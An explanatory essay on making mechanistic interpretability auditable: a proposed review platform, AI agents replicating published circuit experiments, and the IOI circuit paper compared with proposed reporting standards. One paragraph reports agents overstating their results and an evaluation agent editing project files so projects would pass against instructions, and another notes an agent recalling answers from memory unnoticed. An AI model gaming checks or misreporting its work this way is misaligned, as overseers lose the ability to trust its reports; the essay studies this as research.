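Some disagreements appear only when researchers compare papers. *A Toy Model of Universality* and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* both passed peer review, but they give conflicting accounts of how small networks multiply group elements. A third paper reconciled them in 2025. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), that paper showed that both accounts were partly right but could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed.

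Lan and colleagues argue that such cases need continuous review. They propose a public platform where researchers attach replications, failed attempts, criticisms and small follow-up results to existing papers. Much of this information is now in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where outsiders can't find it and it may disappear. Practices that prove useful on the platform would become guidelines, which the community could keep revising. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that readers could see what else was affected if one failed.

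The example supports only part of this proposal. Peer review of each paper separately did not settle the question, but an ordinary paper did, two years after the first of the conflicting accounts. That paper had to supply a new unifying theory as well as a record of the disagreement. A platform might have drawn attention to the conflict sooner, but people would still have to do the checking, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform would be of little use without active participation.

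The guidelines are meant to be minimal and to serve as guides, "not doctrines", because a completed checklist can create a false sense of rigour. There is precedent in biology, where a standard sets the minimum information that a paper must report about experiments with microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. It makes experiments easier to interpret and compare without dictating what counts as a good result.

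### AI agents as replicators

Checking a paper would take less work if AI agents could repeat its experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six published circuits. They told it which components belonged to each circuit and asked it to work out what each component did. It could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and write its own prompts, and it used about 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then matched the agent's explanations to the published ones.

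The agent did fairly well, although it rarely matched the experts completely. But when the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the classes of head, their roles and many of their exact positions from memory. The list wasn't perfect, since it included five duplicate token heads and Wang and colleagues found three. GPT-5 also remembered the circuit. During the original test, Claude had given no sign of recognising the task and had mostly avoided the paper's terminology, so this memorisation would have been easy to miss.

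Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on its experiments by mixing the results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance fell substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was shuffled, so memory alone can't explain the agent's success. Below that level performance hardly changed, perhaps because the real pattern was still visible or because the agent filled the gaps from memory. Another control would be to renumber the heads within each layer. This leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but an agent that relied on memory would assign roles to the wrong heads.

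The published answer may also be wrong. One head in Pythia-160M's IOI circuit was labelled a "previous token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support the label. On 150 passages of ordinary text, the researchers found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. It might do so more reliably on IOI prompts, in which case the label would be right for the circuit but misleading as a general description. Either way, scoring the agent by its agreement with the paper would have penalised it for reasonably doubting the label.

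Haklay and colleagues tried a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. Wang and colleagues' grouping of the IOI heads scored 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.28 for random groupings. The result supports the grouping, but it doesn't show that the descriptions of what each group does are correct.

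Agents can also report success too readily. One agent in Bai and colleagues' study concluded that its results "strongly support" its account of the IOI circuit, although the circuit's logit difference was −4.2% of the model's. In early trials, MechEvalAgent itself sometimes edited a project's files so that the project would pass, despite instructions not to, so the researchers restricted its access to files and tracked changes.

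A harder test gives the agent a claim but no paper or code. Wang, Fang and colleagues did this with 16 recent papers in *Mechanist* (2026), so the agents had to design their own experiments. Three human experts gave the researchers' system, also called Mechanist, average scores of 83–92% for its data, design, execution and analysis, ahead of Claude Code and an older system called AI Scientist. On safety topics it scored only 67%. The experts were rating the quality of the experiments, not the share of claims that held up. The agents also knew the original authors' conclusions. Including some false claims would show whether an agent can reject them.

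### The IOI paper as a worked example

Wang and colleagues published the IOI circuit in 2022, before anyone had proposed most of these standards. The table compares their paper with the standards.

| Item | What Wang and colleagues reported | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Means over ABC prompts, template by template, at specific token positions | They described edges but tested nodes |
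| Faithfulness | Average logit differences, with a gap of 0.46 | An interval for the 87%, and the spread of errors across prompts |
| Completeness | Random subsets, whole classes and a greedy search | Why the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09 |
| Minimality | A removal test for each of the 26 heads | How large an effect is large enough, and how heads outside the circuit would score |
| Stability | One circuit, found by hand | Whether new prompts or another analyst would lead to the same heads |
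| Comparison with chance | A comparison with a simpler, naive circuit | How random circuits would score |
| Assumptions | Experiments on backup heads | A list of the assumptions behind the causal claim |
| Scope | One model and 15 templates, with the MLP blocks left running | Which extra paths matter when both names are repeated |

Lin and Liu apply their protocol to Wang and colleagues' paper and identify three assumptions. The circuit must include every route by which the model does the task, patching must not activate other routes, and the logit difference must capture the behaviour. They say that the first two need testing, and criticise Wang and colleagues for not addressing Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel routes. The criticism is unfair, since Makelov and colleagues published a year later. Wang and colleagues did look for other routes, and they reported evidence against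 the first assumption from their greedy search. The protocol would have added a statement of how far the causal claim holds given that evidence.

Stability is the hardest item to apply. Nobody can repeat a manual search 100 times, and an analyst who has already found the circuit can't search again without being influenced by the answer. Researchers can repeat the search with automated methods, but this measures the stability of those methods rather than that of the original search. A repeat search by a second team that hadn't seen the answer would be a better test, though it would now be hard to find a team, human or AI, that doesn't know the IOI circuit.

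Other researchers have since filled many of the remaining gaps. Miller and colleagues ablated the edges and measured the spread across prompts, Shi and colleagues compared the circuit with random ones, and Nainani and colleagues added the missing paths. They could do this because Wang and colleagues had named every head and described the ablation, and because their prompt generator, which Méloux and colleagues also used, is available. Later researchers can calculate a missing confidence interval themselves, but can't easily reconstruct a missing prompt set or an undocumented ablation.
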